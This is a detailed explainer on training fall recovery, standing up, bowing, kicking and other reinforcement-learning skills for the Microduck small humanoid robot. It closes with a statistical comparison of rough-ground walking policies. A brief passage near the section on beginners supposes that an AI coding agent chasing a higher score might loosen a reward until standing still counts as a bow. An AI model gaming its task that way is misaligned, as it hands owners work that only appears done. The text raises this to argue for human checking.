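The three gravity numbers in the observation are enough to distinguish standing from lying down, and one side of the body from another. In this table, they are measured along the robot's forward, left and up directions.

| Position | Gravity arrow |
|---|---|
| Standing | (0, 0, −1) |
| Leaning forward by 37° | (0.60, 0, −0.80) |
| Face down | (1, 0, 0) |
| On its back | (−1, 0, 0) |
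| On its left side | (0, 1, 0) |

A simple program could report a fall whenever the third number stays above −0.8 for a few steps in a row. It would have to ignore this rule during some skills, because a forward roll deliberately turns the robot face down and then onto its back, and picking up an object tips the body forward.

Tilt is a rather late sign of a fall, so some robots also track their centre of mass. A standing robot is stable if its centre of mass is above the support polygon, the area enclosed by its feet. NAO, an older small humanoid, starts a protective movement when its centre of mass leaves this area, according to NAOqi's *Fall manager*. This movement takes priority over everything else it is doing. NAO braces with its arms, then switches off its motor stiffness to cushion the landing.

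Testing for a fall by checking whether the centre of mass is outside the support polygon suits slow, careful walking better than gaits from reinforcement learning. *Falling*, from the documentation of the robot football team B-Human, notes that the centre of mass is often outside the polygon during a learned walk. The team had to add a scaling factor to avoid false alarms, and it uses a large torso tilt as a backup test.

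Some robots go limp after a fall and stay down. Menlo's *Robot Control* describes a mode that the Asimov robot enters automatically when it detects a fall, in which its motors stop resisting movement. This is sensible for a heavy robot that might hurt someone by thrashing on the floor. Microduck is much less dangerous if it thrashes, so its software can let it try to stand.

### The stand-up task

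Seeed Studio lists a separate task for standing up, Mjlab-StandUp-Flat-MicroDuck. Unlike in the walking task, the simulated robots have to begin on the floor. They need to start face down, face up and sitting, with their joints at many different angles, because a real robot rarely lands in a neat pose. Training also has to omit the rule that ends an attempt when the body tips over, or attempts would end immediately.

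*Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) names complex contact patterns as one reason getting up is harder to learn than walking. Almost any part of the body may have to push, and different parts are useful at different points in the movement, so the task needs the version of the twin with all the contact shapes.

The reward has to favour progress long before the robot can stand. A simple version, with invented numbers, could award points per second for being upright and for height:

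r = (1 − g_z) / 2 + z / z_stand

Here g_z is the third gravity number, z is the trunk's height, and z_stand is the trunk's height when the robot stands, taken as 15 cm.

| Position | Upright | Height | Points per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its back, trunk at 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Sitting upright, trunk at 7 cm | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| Standing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With this reward, many robots would learn to sit up and stop. Suppose a robot is sitting with five seconds left. If it stays there, it earns 7.3 points. If it tries to stand, it spends one second on the attempt, earns 1.2 points during that second, and then either stands or lies on its back for the remaining four. With a probability p of success, it can expect

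1.2 + 4 × (2.0p + 0.7(1 − p)) = 4.0 + 5.2p

An attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds at least 64% of the time, and a robot that has never practised standing up won't succeed that often. If the designer adds 3 points per second for having the trunk at full height, the expected total becomes 4.0 + 17.2p, where p is the success rate, and a rate of about 20% is enough. The designer could also support the simulated robot with an upward force at first and gradually remove it.

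The robot also has to stay up after it rises. Without a reward for holding the final pose, a policy could throw the body upright and let it topple over the other way. A useful measure is the capture point, where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. Its horizontal distance from the centre of mass is v · √(h/g), where v is the horizontal speed of the centre of mass, h is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This is the same as the extra step after a push of speed v. If Microduck finishes rising with its centre of mass moving forwards at 0.2 metres per second, the capture point is 2.5 cm ahead of the centre of mass. If that point is beyond its toes, the robot has to take a step. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* gives the critic the capture point error during training, along with the body's height,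 speed and momentum.

The movement must also be gentle enough for real motors. He et al. first train a robot to get up with few restrictions on how it moves, then train it to make the movement slower and smoother. Microduck needs to keep some torque in reserve because its servos have a fifth less torque at 6.5 volts than at 8.2 volts. A movement that needs 90% of the torque available at 8.2 volts can't be completed at 6.5 volts.

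### Separate or combined policies

Seeed Studio also lists Mjlab-VelStand-Flat-MicroDuck, which combines walking and fall recovery in one policy. This policy needs no fall detector because it receives the gravity arrow at every step and learns a suitable response to each position. The robot can also react while it is falling, for instance by catching itself on its head and pushing back up. A separate stand-up policy needs other software to recognise the fall, start the recovery and later return control to the walking policy, and these switches can go wrong.

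A separate policy for getting up is easier to train, however. The rewards for walking and standing up conflict, since a robot on its back has to bend its legs far from the standing pose that the walking reward favours. A single policy for both skills would also get little practice at getting up. If attempts last 20 seconds, a quarter of them start on the floor and getting up takes two seconds, only 2.5% of the training steps involve getting up, or about 2,500 in a round of 98,304. Every simulated robot would also need the full set of contact shapes, even while walking.

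*Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) resolves the conflict over rewards by rewarding the robot differently when it is on the floor. The method uses two discriminators, networks that learn to distinguish the robot's movements from recorded examples, and rewards the policy when they can't. One discriminator covers recovery and the other covers walking and running. The training program switches between them when the body's tilt crosses 37°, according to The Brief's *One robot policy walks, runs, and gets up* (2026). The resulting policy, trained with only three recorded movements, makes 50 decisions per second on a real G1 and needs no signal to switch between recovery and walking or running. A Microduck designer could switch off the posture reward past the same tilt, without using any recordings.

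According to B-Human's *Stand Up*, the team's Booster K1 football robots first try to get up with a fast policy and use a slower one for every later attempt. The fast policy was trained with an adapted version of mjlab's example tasks. The software aborts attempts that can't succeed, to prevent damage. Switching policies after a failure makes sense because repeating a movement helps only if the failure was partly bad luck. If each attempt had an independent 70% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 97% of the time, but a robot stuck under a sofa would probably fail all three in the same way.

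Microduck seems to use one official policy for both walking and getting up. None of the nine official files is specifically for getting up, and Seeed Studio's demonstration has no key for it. *Policies* lists the role of alpha_walking as "walking / velstand", which suggests that the official walking policy also handles recovery. If so, its training included time on the floor, unlike that of a policy trained only on the flat walking task. The label is fairly weak evidence, though, because it could also describe a slot that accepts either kind of policy.

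### Which falls Microduck can recover from

Pollen Robotics describes the skill on its product page as getting from "flat on its back to standing". Popular Science reports that videos show this too. In its press kit, Pollen claims the robot can recover from "many common fall positions" but doesn't list them. They probably include lying face down, since a robot that walks forwards will often fall on its face, but Pollen specifies only the back. A separate official policy covers sitting down and standing up.

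Pollen has published no success rate for getting up from any position. A video shows that a recovery is possible, but not how many attempts it took. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The success rate would also depend on the floor, the battery and whether the robot had space to move its legs, and standing up on roller skates is a separate problem.

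Occasional failures to get up matter less on this robot than on most. The Pollen Robotics launch post presents self-recovery mainly as a convenience during experiments, since the developer doesn't have to pick up the robot after every failed attempt. If it gets up nine times out of ten, the developer only has to pick it up after about one fall in ten.

### Recovery in larger robots

Robots fell in 26 of 46 trials at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest, and people had to intervene in 25 of those trials, according to He et al. At the time, engineers mostly tried to prevent falls, because a fall could destroy a tall, heavy robot.

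*FRASA*, a 2024 project, is a close precursor to Microduck's recovery training. It taught the SigmaBan humanoid to stand up from lying face down and face up, with training in MuJoCo and a demonstration on the physical robot. The simulation used servo models from BAM, as Microduck's walking training does. Motor errors probably matter even more in standing up than in walking, because several joints may have to work near their limits at the same time.

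Researchers then extended the approach to larger robots and rougher ground. He et al. got a G1 to stand up from both its front and its back on six kinds of terrain, whereas the manufacturer's controller could only get it up from its back on flat ground. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (Huang, Ren et al., 2025) describes HoST, a system trained without any recorded movements to copy. The robot stood up indoors and outdoors, and coped with outside forces and a 12 kg load. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from A Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li et al.) describes FIRM, which uses one policy to try to prevent a fall, soften the impact if it can't, and then stand the robot up.

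These systems can perform very differently in someone else's test. Wizwand's *Stand-Up Recovery on Simulated Terrains* lists results from February 2026 for HoST, FIRM and a newer system, VIGOR. The teacher in the first row is a policy given information a real robot wouldn't have.

| Policy | Success | Safe success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 97.7% | 93.0% | 4.0 s |
| VIGOR | 89.5% | 86.7% | 4.9 s |
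| FIRM | 30.8% | 21.4% | 3.1 s |
| HoST | 15.2% | 12.8% | 2.7 s |

HoST's 15.2% looks poor compared with its demonstrations on a real robot, most likely because the test used terrains and starting poses outside HoST's training. VIGOR's developers probably chose those conditions. The table doesn't give the number of trials, but the gap is still a reason to read "many common falls" cautiously, because a recovery policy that works in the positions its developers tried may fail in most others.

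Other research tries to make the fall itself less harmful. Yun and Goswami (2014), in *Tripod Fall*, proposed stopping the robot partway down, so that less of its potential energy turns into speed. Microduck would release 0.86 joules if it fell until its centre of mass was 4 cm above the floor, but only 0.55 joules if it caught itself on its beak with its centre of mass at 8 cm. Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use training to find such protective movements, because they consider a humanoid's weight and height a danger to nearby objects as well as to the robot.

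The protective movement also has to start at the right time. *SafeFall* (2025) uses a small network with memory to predict falls, and keeps its protective policy inactive until a fall is unavoidable. A false alarm would make the robot dive to the floor unnecessarily, while a late prediction would leave it too little time to brace. Microduck goes from a slight lean to a steep one in about 0.4 seconds, which leaves little margin for either error.

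*Robot Crash Course* rewards a falling robot for landing softly, protecting the parts that the designer marks as critical, and ending in a chosen pose. For Microduck, the designer could mark the beak and choose a pose from which the robot gets up reliably. Pollen's developers may be working on something similar, since the policy that apirrone published in *new_velstand_test* is from a branch of Pollen's training code called "protective_fall". The policy comes without test results, and apirrone exported it from code with unsaved changes, so other developers can't reproduce it exactly.

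## Other skills and how owners add new ones

Walking and getting up seem to share one of Microduck's nine official policy files. The other eight cover standing, sitting, reaching for the ground, kicking with either foot, rolling forward, and moving and crouching on roller skates. Pollen's developers train these with PPO too. The starting position, the meaning of the command and the reward differ from one skill to the next.

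### Sitting, picking up and kicking

For sitting and standing, the command is a posture flag, a number that selects one of two poses. The reward has to favour reaching and holding the selected pose, and the hard part is getting there gently. Suppose the robot earns 2 points for each second in the requested pose. If it drops into a sitting position in 0.2 seconds instead of lowering itself over one second, it gains an extra 1.6 points, but its trunk would hit the floor at about 1.25 metres per second after a free fall of 8 cm. The penalty for such a hard impact therefore has to exceed 1.6 points. To stand up again, the robot first has to bring its weight over its feet.

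Picking something up depends on timing. Seeed Studio describes the task as a descent, a hold and a rise, with rewards for following a target pose and for recovering afterwards. The policy has no memory or clock, so its command includes the phase φ, which runs from 0 at the start of the movement to 1 at the end. In the phase-based skills that owners have published, the network receives the phase as two numbers, cos(2πφ) and sin(2πφ), which change smoothly and return to their starting values at the end of the movement. A single number would jump from 1 back to 0 at the end of each cycle, although the robot is standing in the same pose at both moments.

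Reaching down also moves the head forward, and the head is heavy for such a small robot. If the head and neck weigh 200 g and move forward by 6 cm, the other 600 g have to move back by about 2 cm to keep the centre of mass in place. Holding a 100 g object in the beak, 8 cm in front of the feet, makes this harder because it shifts the combined centre of mass forward by about 0.9 cm. The policy can detect the extra weight only through its effect on the joints and the body's tilt.

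The kicking policies have to hit a 70 mm, 15 g ball without any information about where it is. The simulator tracks the ball's position, so the reward can include the ball's forward speed, along with points for staying upright. The policy learns a swing that passes through where the ball usually is, so someone or something else has to put the robot in the right position. If a narrow toe hits the ball 1 cm off centre, the ball leaves at an angle of about 17° and misses a target one metre away by 30 cm.

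When Microduck kicks a ball, standing on one foot while the other leg swings is much harder than moving the ball, especially because its ankles can't roll sideways. The ball is so light that sending it off at 1 metre per second changes the robot's speed by only about 2 cm per second. The reward also has to cover the end of the movement, since Pollen Robotics promises a kick followed by "straight back to walking".

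### Rolling and skating

In a forward roll, the robot tips onto its head, turns over onto its back and comes up on its feet. As with getting up, training has to let the body tip over and needs the twin with the full set of contact shapes. A reward for being upright isn't enough. If θ is the angle through which the body has turned forward, the gravity arrow is

(sin θ, 0, −cos θ)

After a full forward roll, the robot's orientation is the same as if it had never moved, so orientation alone can't be used to reward the roll. The designer can instead add up the forward turning rate over time and award points for progress, up to one full turn. Without that limit, a robot could earn more by rolling across the room. It also needs a reward for stopping on its feet. The roll is hard to discover by trial and error because a half-finished attempt leaves the robot on its back, worse off than if it had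 stood still.

The wheels of the roller skates have no motors. The reward can resemble the one for walking, with points for matching a commanded speed, but the penalty for foot slip has to change because a skate is supposed to move over the floor. The robot also has to find a different way to push itself forward. A free wheel offers almost no resistance along its rolling direction, so a leg can push only across it. If the skate points outward by an angle α and the leg pushes across the wheels with force N, the forward part of that force is

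F = N · sin α

Pushing produces no forward force when the skates point straight ahead. When they are turned outward by 20°, the robot gets a forward force of about a third of N. It can turn its feet outward with the hip yaw joints, but the policy has to learn to do this during training. Balance is also harder than in walking, because a walking robot that tips forward can put a foot down in front and push against the floor, while a skate rolls away unless the robot turns it.

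### Programs that use the learned skills

Following a laser dot requires no new movement, only a program that steers the walking policy towards the dot. A simple version could use

turning rate = k · β

where β is the angle to the dot and k sets how sharply the robot turns. With k = 1 per second and the dot 20° to the left, the program would command a left turn of 0.35 radians per second. If the owner wanted the robot to follow a red sock instead, the program would need a different way of finding its target, but the walking policy could stay the same.

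Programmers still have to know how the policy responds to commands. Rok (2026) reports in *quackd* that alpha_walking doesn't move the robot if the commanded speed is too low. A program that slows the robot smoothly as it approaches the dot would stop short of it. Rok also reports that robots with a current software release walk with a newer file, velstand.onnx. Their minimum speed may therefore be different.

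Other programs combine several skills. *MicroDuck Cloud Policies* contains the four official files used in simulated demonstrations where the robot chases a ball, follows a person or brings the ball to its owner. The robot walks with one policy, settles with the standing policy and then kicks with its left or right foot.

Rok's quackd, an unofficial tool, lets a language model choose the skills. The model is given a goal and a list of skills, chooses one, then looks at the camera image and chooses again. In a test in a physics simulation, with a fixed script choosing the skills instead of a language model, a Microduck has found and kicked the ball from all ten starting arrangements, though not in every run of the test. Quackd has not yet controlled a real Microduck.

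### Teaching the robot to bow

Seeed Studio's tutorial explains how to add a skill, using bowing as the example. A shallow bow may not need any training, because the official standing policy already accepts commands for head and body poses. For a deeper bow, the developer can train a separate policy.

To add a skill, an owner first copies the existing task that most resembles the new movement. Seeed Studio recommends the sitting task for switching between two poses, the forward roll for fast movements and the ground-pick task for a bow. Copying works well because mjlab assembles each task from separate blocks for observations, rewards and events, as Zakka and colleagues describe. The owner can replace the pose and some of the rewards while keeping the servo model and the randomization.

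Seeed Studio specifies only the phases of the bow, so the timeline below uses an assumed length of four seconds, the same as neil-jo's bow in *polite-bow*.

| Phase | Time | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 1.0 s | Lower into the bow |
| 0.25 to 0.55 | 1.0 to 2.2 s | Hold |
| 0.55 to 0.85 | 2.2 to 3.4 s | Return to standing |
| 0.85 to 1 | 3.4 to 4.0 s | Settle upright |

During the descent, the target for each joint should move smoothly from its home angle to its angle in the bow. One way to do this is

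target = home + (3x² − 2x³) · (bow − home), with x = φ / 0.25

If the neck has to move 0.35 radians, its target never moves faster than about 0.5 radians per second. Switching to the final pose in a single 20-millisecond step would require 17.5 radians per second.

The developer then sets the joint angles of the bow. Seeed Studio warns that its example values are only a starting point, and the bow's values need checking. In another pose, which Seeed Studio did check in the simulator, the feet are level, and the hip angle minus the knee angle plus the ankle angle is almost exactly zero for each leg. For the bow, the listed angles are −0.20, 0.30 and −0.10 radians, and the same calculation gives −0.60 radians, or 34°. The trunk would apparently have to lean by that much to keep the feet flat. A forward lean would be a deep bow, but a backward lean would be the start of a fall. The developer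 can check the direction by looking at the pose on screen.

The main reward measures how closely the joints follow the timeline, but by itself it is too easy to satisfy. Suppose it averages the squared error over all 14 joints with a tolerance of 0.3 radians, and the listed angles are changes from the home pose. During the hold, a robot that bends its legs correctly but never lowers its neck or head would get 88% of the points, and one that stands still would get 70%. Seeed Studio therefore adds a reward for the result, such as lowering the head, and others for foot contact and finishing upright. The usual penalties cover collisions, abrupt actions and joint limits.

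After writing the reward, the developer gives the task a name so the training program can find it. Before any training, they watch one simulated robot take random actions. This can reveal a foot that starts inside the floor, a joint that turns the wrong way or an attempt that ends immediately. They then do a short test with 64 simulated robots to check that the code runs.

The full run in the tutorial uses 2,048 simulated robots for 2,000 rounds of 24 steps each, a total of about 23 days of simulated experience. Seeed Studio suggests starting with an easy position and a lenient pose reward, then strengthening the rewards for holding and recovering, and finally adding varied starting positions, pushes and backlash. The developer watches the result in the simulator, exports a good checkpoint to ONNX and runs the exported file in the keyboard demonstration. That program needs a new key for the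 bow and code that sends the phase in the same form as during training. The developer copies the policy to a real robot only after this test.

The tutorial gives no results for the bow, but Seeed Studio successfully trained a front-back split, in which the robot moves one foot forward and the other back until they are 9.5 cm apart. By the end of training, the simulated robots were completing 600-step attempts, each with two full splits, without falling.

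Seeed Studio had tried balancing on one leg but replaced it with the split because the split was more feasible. In *flamingo-cycle*, RemiFabre got a simulated Microduck to stand on one leg. It lifts either foot about 9 cm on command and holds the pose for at least ten seconds.

### Where to run the training

An owner with a suitable Nvidia graphics card can train new skills at home. Others can rent a computer or use a Jetson, a small Nvidia board that combines a processor and graphics hardware.

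| Computer | Published example | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 graphics card | Walking, 4,096 robots, 6,000 rounds | 1 h 59 min |
| Hugging Face Jobs | Walking, 4,096 robots, 4,000 rounds | Not given |
| Google Colab | Walking, 4,096 robots, 4,000 rounds | Not given |
| Jetson Orin NX, 16 GB | Front-back split, 2,048 robots, 1,000 rounds | Not given |

Hugging Face charges for Jobs by the second, according to its *LeRobot documentation*. Unsloth's *Deploying with Hugging Face Jobs* gives approximate prices from early 2026, ranging from $0.40 an hour for a small machine with an Nvidia T4 to $1.00 for one with the faster A10G. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* includes a command that lists each machine's current price.

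On the RTX 5090, 4,000 rounds would take about 80 minutes. If an A10G needed three times as long, the run would take four hours and cost $4. If a T4 needed ten times as long, the run would take over 13 hours and cost $5.30, so the T4 could cost more in total despite its lower hourly price. A one-minute test on the A10G costs less than 2 cents. Pollen's developer pack includes some Hugging Face credit, though the product page doesn't give the amount.

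Training on a Jetson has no hourly fee, but the owner has to buy the board. Seeed Studio, which sells these boards, uses an Orin NX with 16 GB of memory in its tutorial *Microduck RL on Jetson* and suggests an AGX Orin with 32 GB for more capacity. For boards with 8 GB, it recommends starting with 1,024 simulated robots. The tutorial uses a modified copy of Pollen's training code, so owners may have to wait for Pollen's latest changes.

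MuJoCo Warp relies on Nvidia hardware for its speed, which makes Macs a poor choice for the official training code. An unofficial version runs on Macs, but its different way of calculating the physics could produce a different policy, so it would be sensible to test the policy in the official simulator before loading it onto a robot. A Mac can run that simulator well enough for a single Microduck, and RemiFabre provides instructions.

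### What a beginner can do

Microduck's creators told Popular Science that even owners with beginner-level programming skills would be able to train the robot. This is realistic for repeating an existing recipe, since someone who can use a command line can install the software, start the official walking task and export the result. arabellako22 did this as a study project in *Microduck flat-walking PPO*, but the resulting policy reached only about half the commanded speed. The Duck Together project's longer run in *MicroDuck RL* also matched the commanded speed less well than alpha_walking. A beginner's trained walk may well be worse than the one the robot came with.

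Making a new skill takes much more knowledge. Even the bow requires changes to several Python files, an understanding of joint angles and some judgement about the reward. The worst mistakes produce no error message. For example, if a joint angle has the wrong sign, training can run for hours and produce a policy that makes the robot lean backwards.

AI coding agents, which can read a project, edit its files and run commands, can do much of this work. An agent could copy the closest task, write the timeline and reward, and register the new skill. It could then run the short test, fix any errors and start a long run on a rented computer. It could also check the geometry of a pose, as in the 34° example above, and compare the individual rewards in the training log. This makes the beginner claim much more plausible, provided the owner can describe the movement and recognise a bad result.

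The owner still needs to watch the robot. If an agent's only goal is a higher score, it might loosen the reward until standing still counts as a bow. The agent can check simulation images to catch this, but the owner decides whether the movement looks right. Someone also has to put the real robot on a clear floor, start the first test and stop it if a servo strains.

### Sharing a policy

Pollen hopes owners will share behaviours with the environments and training recipes needed to reproduce them. A policy published on Hugging Face usually includes the ONNX file, a preview video and a manifest, which is a text file that describes the policy in a form the robot's software can read.

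RemiFabre's manifest for flamingo-cycle records what each command number means, which pose the robot should start from and which version of the training code produced the network. It also lists the policy's limits. In simulation, the robot withstands pushes of up to 0.15 metres per second while standing on one leg, but backward pushes of 0.18 or more can make it fall. RemiFabre hasn't tried the policy on a real robot.

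The same command can have different effects under different policies, which matters when an owner swaps them. The first command slot holds the forward speed for walking, but in flamingo-cycle a 1 in this slot makes the robot lift a foot. If an owner replaced the normal walk with flamingo-cycle without changing the controls, pushing the joystick forward could make the robot stand on one leg.

The manifest also classifies policies as perpetual, like a gait, or episodic, like a bow that ends by itself. The command `robotctl policy load` downloads a perpetual policy and puts it in a slot, such as the one for walking. The owner installs neil-jo's bow as "polite-bow" with `robotctl policy add`, then uses `robotctl robot do` to make the robot bow.

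apirrone's basketball_walk is a perpetual policy from outside the standard set. Its page identifies the exact version of Pollen's training code, from a branch called "ball_walk". Anyone with that code can look up the reward. But the page doesn't describe the movement, the meaning of the commands or any test results. The name could refer to dribbling a basketball or to balancing on top of one, and an owner would have to watch the video to find out.

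Some skills need changes to the robot's software as well as a new network. q2p's *beak-throw* presents a policy that throws a 3 g ball about half a metre. The network moves the body and head, while a modified version of the robot's software opens the beak partway through the swing, within a window of only about a tenth of a second. In all 50 simulated trials, the robot released the ball, threw it far enough and recovered.

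In every trial, the network also output joint angles beyond the allowed limits, typically by 0.75 radians, or 43°. The normal loading check wouldn't catch this. The modified software limits the angles before they reach the servos, so q2p warns owners not to install the network without that software. q2p hasn't tested the throw on a real Microduck, and recommends a padded floor, eye protection and an empty beak for the first attempt.

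## What tests have shown so far

Like the beak throw, most published policies for Microduck have run only in simulation. The most informative published test, also done in simulation, compares the official walking policy, alpha_walking, with two policies trained for rough ground, rough-walk-e and rough-walk-g. In the same 110 rough-ground trials, alpha_walking fell 32 times, rough-walk-e 14 times and rough-walk-g 12 times.

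### Three policies on rough ground

RemiFabre developed both of the newer policies. The first, *rough-walk-e*, is alpha_walking with 800 extra rounds of training on tiles, small stairs, rubble and slopes, in order of difficulty. The second, *rough-walk-g*, started as an untrained network and trained for 3,300 rounds on a similar series of terrains. According to their names, the training runs all date from 30 August 2026, three days after the launch.

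The obstacles are small, but a 2 cm step is a sixth of the length of Microduck's leg, like a 15 cm step for an adult. A 9° slope rises 16 cm per metre, nearly twice as steep as a typical wheelchair ramp. If the robot kept its body at right angles to that slope, its centre of mass would be about 2.3 cm further downhill relative to its feet than on level ground.

| | alpha_walking | rough-walk-e | rough-walk-g |
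|---|---|---|---|
| Falls on rough ground | 32 of 110 | 14 of 110 | 12 of 110 |
| Fall rate | 29.1% | 12.7% | 10.9% |
| 95% confidence interval | 21.4–38.2% | 7.7–20.2% | 6.4–18.1% |
| Motor power on flat ground | 1.03 W | 1.02 W | 1.21 W |
| Turning rate when commanded to turn at 1.0 rad/s | Not given | 0.41 rad/s | 0.29 rad/s |

Only rough-walk-g handled both the 2 cm stairs and the 9° slope. With rough-walk-e, the robot crosses slopes of 6 to 9° and rubble of up to 1.3 cm, neither of which it could cross with alpha_walking, but it falls when going down steps of 2 cm or more. Steps down are hard for a robot that can't see them because it detects the drop only when its foot fails to land. If its weight has already left the other foot, the body falls freely for about 0.06 seconds, enough time for only three decisions.

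Counting falls can make a policy look better than it is, because a stalled robot is less likely to fall. On rubble with bumps of about 2 cm, rough-walk-e makes the robot step in place, and rough-walk-g stalls at about 1.5 cm. Some of the improvement may therefore come from trials in which the robot hardly moved forward, but not all of it, since rough-walk-e crosses ground that alpha_walking couldn't. The results would be more useful if they included the distance covered in each trial.

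### How much of the difference could be luck

A policy that falls in 29% of 110 trials might fall in 25% or 33% of the next 110. The confidence intervals in the table give the range of true fall rates reasonably compatible with each result. They use Wilson's method, which works well for small counts. The interval for alpha_walking doesn't overlap with either of the others.

To compare two policies directly, one can calculate the standard error of the difference between their fall rates:

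SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two fall rates and n is the number of trials per policy. For alpha_walking and rough-walk-e, the standard error is 5.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference.

| Comparison | Difference in fall rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| alpha_walking minus rough-walk-e | 16.4 points | 5.8 to 26.9 |
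| alpha_walking minus rough-walk-g | 18.2 points | 7.9 to 28.5 |
| rough-walk-e minus rough-walk-g | 1.8 points | −6.7 to 10.3 |

If alpha_walking and rough-walk-e were equally good, a gap in falls as large as theirs would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000. For alpha_walking and rough-walk-g, the chance is less than 1 in 1,000. The test gives no reason to call rough-walk-g sturdier overall than rough-walk-e, because two equally good policies would differ by at least two falls, as these did, about three times in four. If their true fall rates were 12.7% and 10.9%, it would take about 4,900 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is practical in a simulator that runs thousands of robots at once.

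These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which may not be true. RemiFabre gives the total number of falls but not the number of trials on each kind of ground. Suppose the 110 trials were ten attempts at each of 11 obstacles. If most attempts at the same obstacle ended the same way, the 110 trials would provide much less information than 110 independent ones. The advantage of rough-walk-e over alpha_walking would still be detectable if they provided as much information as 55 independent trials, but not if they provided only as much as 37.

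The policies may have faced identical situations, in which case comparing them one situation at a time would be better but would hardly change the conclusions. The difference between alpha_walking and rough-walk-e would be least convincing if they never fell in the same situation, but even then a split of 32 falls to 14 would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The case most favourable to rough-walk-g is that rough-walk-e fell in the same 12 situations as rough-walk-g, plus two more. Even then, both extra falls would belong to the same policy by chance half the time.

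Choosing the best result from several experiments also tends to select a lucky one. Judging by the letters in the names, there may have been as many as seven experiments, A to G. If seven policies all had a true fall rate of 15%, the best score among them would average about 10% in a test of this size. Rough-walk-g's true fall rate may therefore be somewhat higher than measured, but this effect is far too small to explain the gap to 29%. Both new policies probably fall less than alpha_walking on this kind of ground, which is also the kind they trained on.

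### The manufacturer's own engineer

The comparison comes from inside Pollen, though the policies are hosted on a personal account. RemiFabre signed *Reachy 2 humanoid*, a forum post announcing the software for Pollen's larger robot, as "Remi (Pollen Robotics, now part of Hugging Face)". Remi Fabre is also listed as a member of Pollen Robotics on Hugging Face. The training runs are in Pollen's workspace, and the code is in a branch of the company's repository.

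The official policy's 32 falls are fairly credible because the Pollen employee who reported them had little reason to make the company's policy look bad. The new policies' scores deserve a little more caution because the same employee trained them. Anyone can download both policies and the code branch to try them in simulation, but nobody outside Pollen seems to have published a repeat of the 110 trials.

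Working at Pollen also let RemiFabre train rough-walk-e starting from alpha_walking's checkpoint. Most owners don't have that checkpoint and can't rebuild it from the official ONNX file. Unless Pollen shares it, an owner who wants to adapt the official walk has to train a similar walk first.

### Power and turning

Although rough-walk-g falls less often than alpha_walking, it uses 17% more motor power. This should have little effect on battery life. If the figure measures electrical power, the extra 0.18 watts would use about 1% of a 2,600 mAh, 7.4-volt battery per hour. Heat is the bigger concern. The servo model used in training doesn't simulate servo temperature, which RemiFabre advises owners to watch during long walks.

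Both new policies, rough-walk-e and rough-walk-g, turn slowly. At the highest turning command they trained on, 1.0 radian per second, the robot should turn to face the other way in 3.1 seconds. It would take 7.7 seconds with rough-walk-e and 10.8 seconds with rough-walk-g. This matters in a small room, or when a program is following a moving laser dot.

With rough-walk-e, a program can partly compensate by commanding a faster turn, because the policy's response is fairly predictable. A command of 0.5 produces 0.22 radians per second and a command of 1.0 produces 0.41, so a program would need to command about 0.7 to get 0.3. With rough-walk-g, the robot can't reach 0.3 within the range of commands used in training. The official policy can turn faster than either, but RemiFabre describes its response as less linear and gives no figures for it.

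For most owners, rough-walk-e looks like the better first choice. It uses no more power than alpha_walking, though it recovers slightly less well from pushes. It started from a gait that Pollen ships with the robot, so it has a better chance of working on hardware than a gait trained from scratch. RemiFabre had not run it on a real robot and suggests starting on flat ground, then trying the edge of a doormat or carpet, then a gentle ramp.

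### Can other people reproduce the walk?

People outside Pollen have trained their own walking policies with the company's published code, which shows that the code and instructions work on other computers, including rented ones. It is harder to tell whether these policies are as good as the official one, because the developers measured different things.

The best documented of these runs is arabellako22's *Microduck flat-walking PPO*, in which the robot averaged 0.258 metres per second when commanded to walk at 0.50. Its average speed ranged from 0.221 to 0.295 across ten eight-second tests. The average error was 0.244 metres per second, almost exactly the difference between the commanded and average speeds. The error would have been larger if the robot had alternated between too fast and too slow, so it must have been too slow nearly all the time.

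The test may make the policy look worse than it is. The two rough-ground policies trained on forward speeds of up to 0.4 metres per second, and HannesVonEssen also gives 0.4 as Microduck's normal walking speed. If arabellako22's training used the same limit, the commanded speed of 0.50 was faster than any the robot had practised. Measured against 0.4, its speed was 65% of the target instead of 52%, which is still slow. Repeating the test at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would show whether the robot lags at every speed or only near the top of its range.

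The robot didn't fall in any of the ten runs, but they total only 80 seconds of walking. A robot that falls once every 27 seconds on average would still have about a 5% chance of walking for 80 seconds without falling. arabellako22 notes that the ten evaluation seeds (starting numbers for the simulator's random choices) test only one trained policy. Training again with the same code but a different seed could produce a faster or slower gait.

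Such a second policy may already exist. neil-jo trained a policy on the same task for the same 4,000 rounds, with the same number of simulated robots and the same version of Pollen's code. Its page gives no measurements of speed or falls, but anyone could run both policies through arabellako22's test. If both walked at about half the commanded speed, the cause would probably be the recipe or the length of training. If only one did, luck in training would be a more likely explanation.

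The Duck Together project describes its policy in *MicroDuck RL* as an intermediate baseline. The policy tracks speed less well than alpha_walking, but the project doesn't say by how much. The project publishes the final checkpoint, settings and changes to Pollen's code, so another developer can continue the training.

Training length may explain much of the gap. The alpha_walking checkpoint that RemiFabre started from is called model_9999, so it was probably trained for 10,000 rounds if the count began at zero. arabellako22 stopped after 4,000 rounds and Duck Together after 6,000. The official policy may also have been trained on different terrain, so longer training on the flat task might not be enough to match it.

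A proper attempt to reproduce the official result would use Pollen's settings for alpha_walking, run the full 10,000 rounds with perhaps five seeds, and test all the resulting policies alongside the official one. At the speed of Duck Together's graphics card, the training would take about 17 hours. The runs published so far support the claim that an owner can train a working walk at home, but not that it will be as good as Pollen's.

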